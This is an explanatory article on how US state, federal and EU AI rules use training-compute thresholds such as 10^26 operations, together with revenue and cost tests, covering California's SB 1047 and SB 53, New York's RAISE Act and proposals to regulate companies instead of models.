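President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule that would have turned the order's reporting duties into permanent regulations. The department had proposed in September 2024 that companies report every quarter on models above 10^26 operations and on large computing clusters. The proposal kept the order's threshold for models but raised one of the conditions for clusters, the speed of the network links, from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

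The duties failed because they rested on one president's order, which the next president could revoke with a signature, not because the threshold had gone out of date. Known models had only just reached 10^26, and officials had used their power to revise the technical conditions. The states that adopted the threshold put it into statutes, which last longer but are harder to amend.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53 in California

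Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, went through several definitions of a covered model in 2024. An early version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The second test was an attempt to keep the capability level fixed, so as methods improved, it would have covered models trained with less and less compute. But a small developer would have had to work out how its model compared with a hypothetical one from 2024.

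Legislators replaced that test with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, calculated from cloud prices at the start of training. To be covered, a model now had to exceed both this amount and the compute threshold. This moved the boundary in the opposite direction, because $100 million buys more compute every year. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, it already bought 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Two years later, with prices halved, it would buy almost 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, so the cost test would exempt more and more models above the compute threshold.

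The bill also covered modified versions of these models if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the compute figures every year, while the cost limits would have changed only with inflation. This gave a regulator a clearer instruction to keep revising the compute figures than any other scheme legislators in these states passed.

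Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This objection to using size as the only test would apply even if the threshold were regularly updated.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold and dropped the $100 million test. The law, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more compute than that, including compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Companies that train such a model must publish certain information about it and report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish and follow a detailed plan for managing catastrophic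 risks.

SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to review these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department has to consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply, how hard the test is to carry out and whether outsiders could check the answer. Heim and Koessler had used largely the same criteria to compare compute with its alternatives. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to pass another law to raise the 10^26 threshold.

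The definition already leaves a gap. OpenAI would probably count as a large frontier developer because of GPT-4.5, but the duties tied to a new frontier model would not apply to a model that used as little compute as its successor, GPT-5. The largest companies publish safety information about such models anyway.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act at first used tests based on the cost of computing. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. It also covered models distilled from these if the distillation cost more than $5 million, an unusual attempt to regulate small models that learn from large ones.

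Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended version keeps the 10^26 threshold but replaces the spending test with a test of whether a company's annual revenue exceeds $500 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also uses the 10^26 threshold.

Using the same threshold in every state is convenient for companies, which can do one calculation for all of them. The states' agreement is weak evidence that 10^26 is the right threshold, because they copied the White House's 2023 figure. It also makes the threshold harder to change, since companies would need a separate calculation for the first state to change it.

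### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, that the law should target companies rather than models. They suggested a threshold based on annual spending on AI research and development, perhaps $1 billion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute alone in 2024, so such a threshold would have covered the company whatever the size of its latest model.

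Their other main argument is that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves. Whether thieves can steal a model's parameters depends on the company's security. A model that staff use internally can cause harm before anyone outside knows it exists. A company may also combine several models, or run one for much longer on a hard problem, and a single model's training compute doesn't reflect either practice. Bank regulators similarly supervise a whole bank, not only each of its loans.

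Revenue is easier to check than research spending, because companies already report it for tax and accounting. But it is a poor measure of what a laboratory can build. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised billions of dollars from investors before it had a product to sell. Under California's law, it would be exempt from the heavier duties even if it trained the world's most powerful model. A developer that releases its model parameters for free, as DeepSeek does, might also have little revenue. Revenue can also overstate what a company can build, since a large retailer or bank easily exceeds $500 million without doing any AI research.

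A spending test would cover a rich start-up, but it needs a definition of AI research that companies cannot easily get around by relabelling costs or moving them to a partner. It would also miss a small company that found a much cheaper method. The expert group that advised Newsom after the veto was wary of tests based on general company size because a small company can have a very large effect. A regulator also cannot use a company test to decide which of a developer's many models to examine.

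California and New York therefore use both compute and revenue. A company's revenue matters only if it has trained a model above 10^26 operations, so a large retailer that only uses other people's models has no duties. The revenue test protects small developers from the most expensive requirements. However, the laws do not cover a rich company whose best models stay below 10^26, the problem Ball and Ramakrishnan most wanted to solve.

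### The rules compared

The table gives the main rules as they stood in late November 2026, along with New York's, which had been passed but was not yet in effect.

| Rule | Measure | Number | Companion test | How the number can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Training compute | More than 10^23 FLOP | Generates text, speech, or images or video from text, and can do a wide range of tasks | The Commission revises its guidelines |
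| EU, systemic risk | Cumulative training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | Developers can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate models below the number | Delegated act, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| EU, modified model | Compute used for the modification | More than one third of the original model's | The original is a general-purpose model | The Commission revises its guidelines |
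| California, SB 53 | Training compute, including later modifications | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Yearly recommendations from a state department, then a new law |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | A new law |
| US federal government | None since January 2025 | None | None | Not applicable |

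The EU can change its main compute threshold more quickly than California or New York can change theirs, yet known models exceed the EU's threshold by a wider margin.
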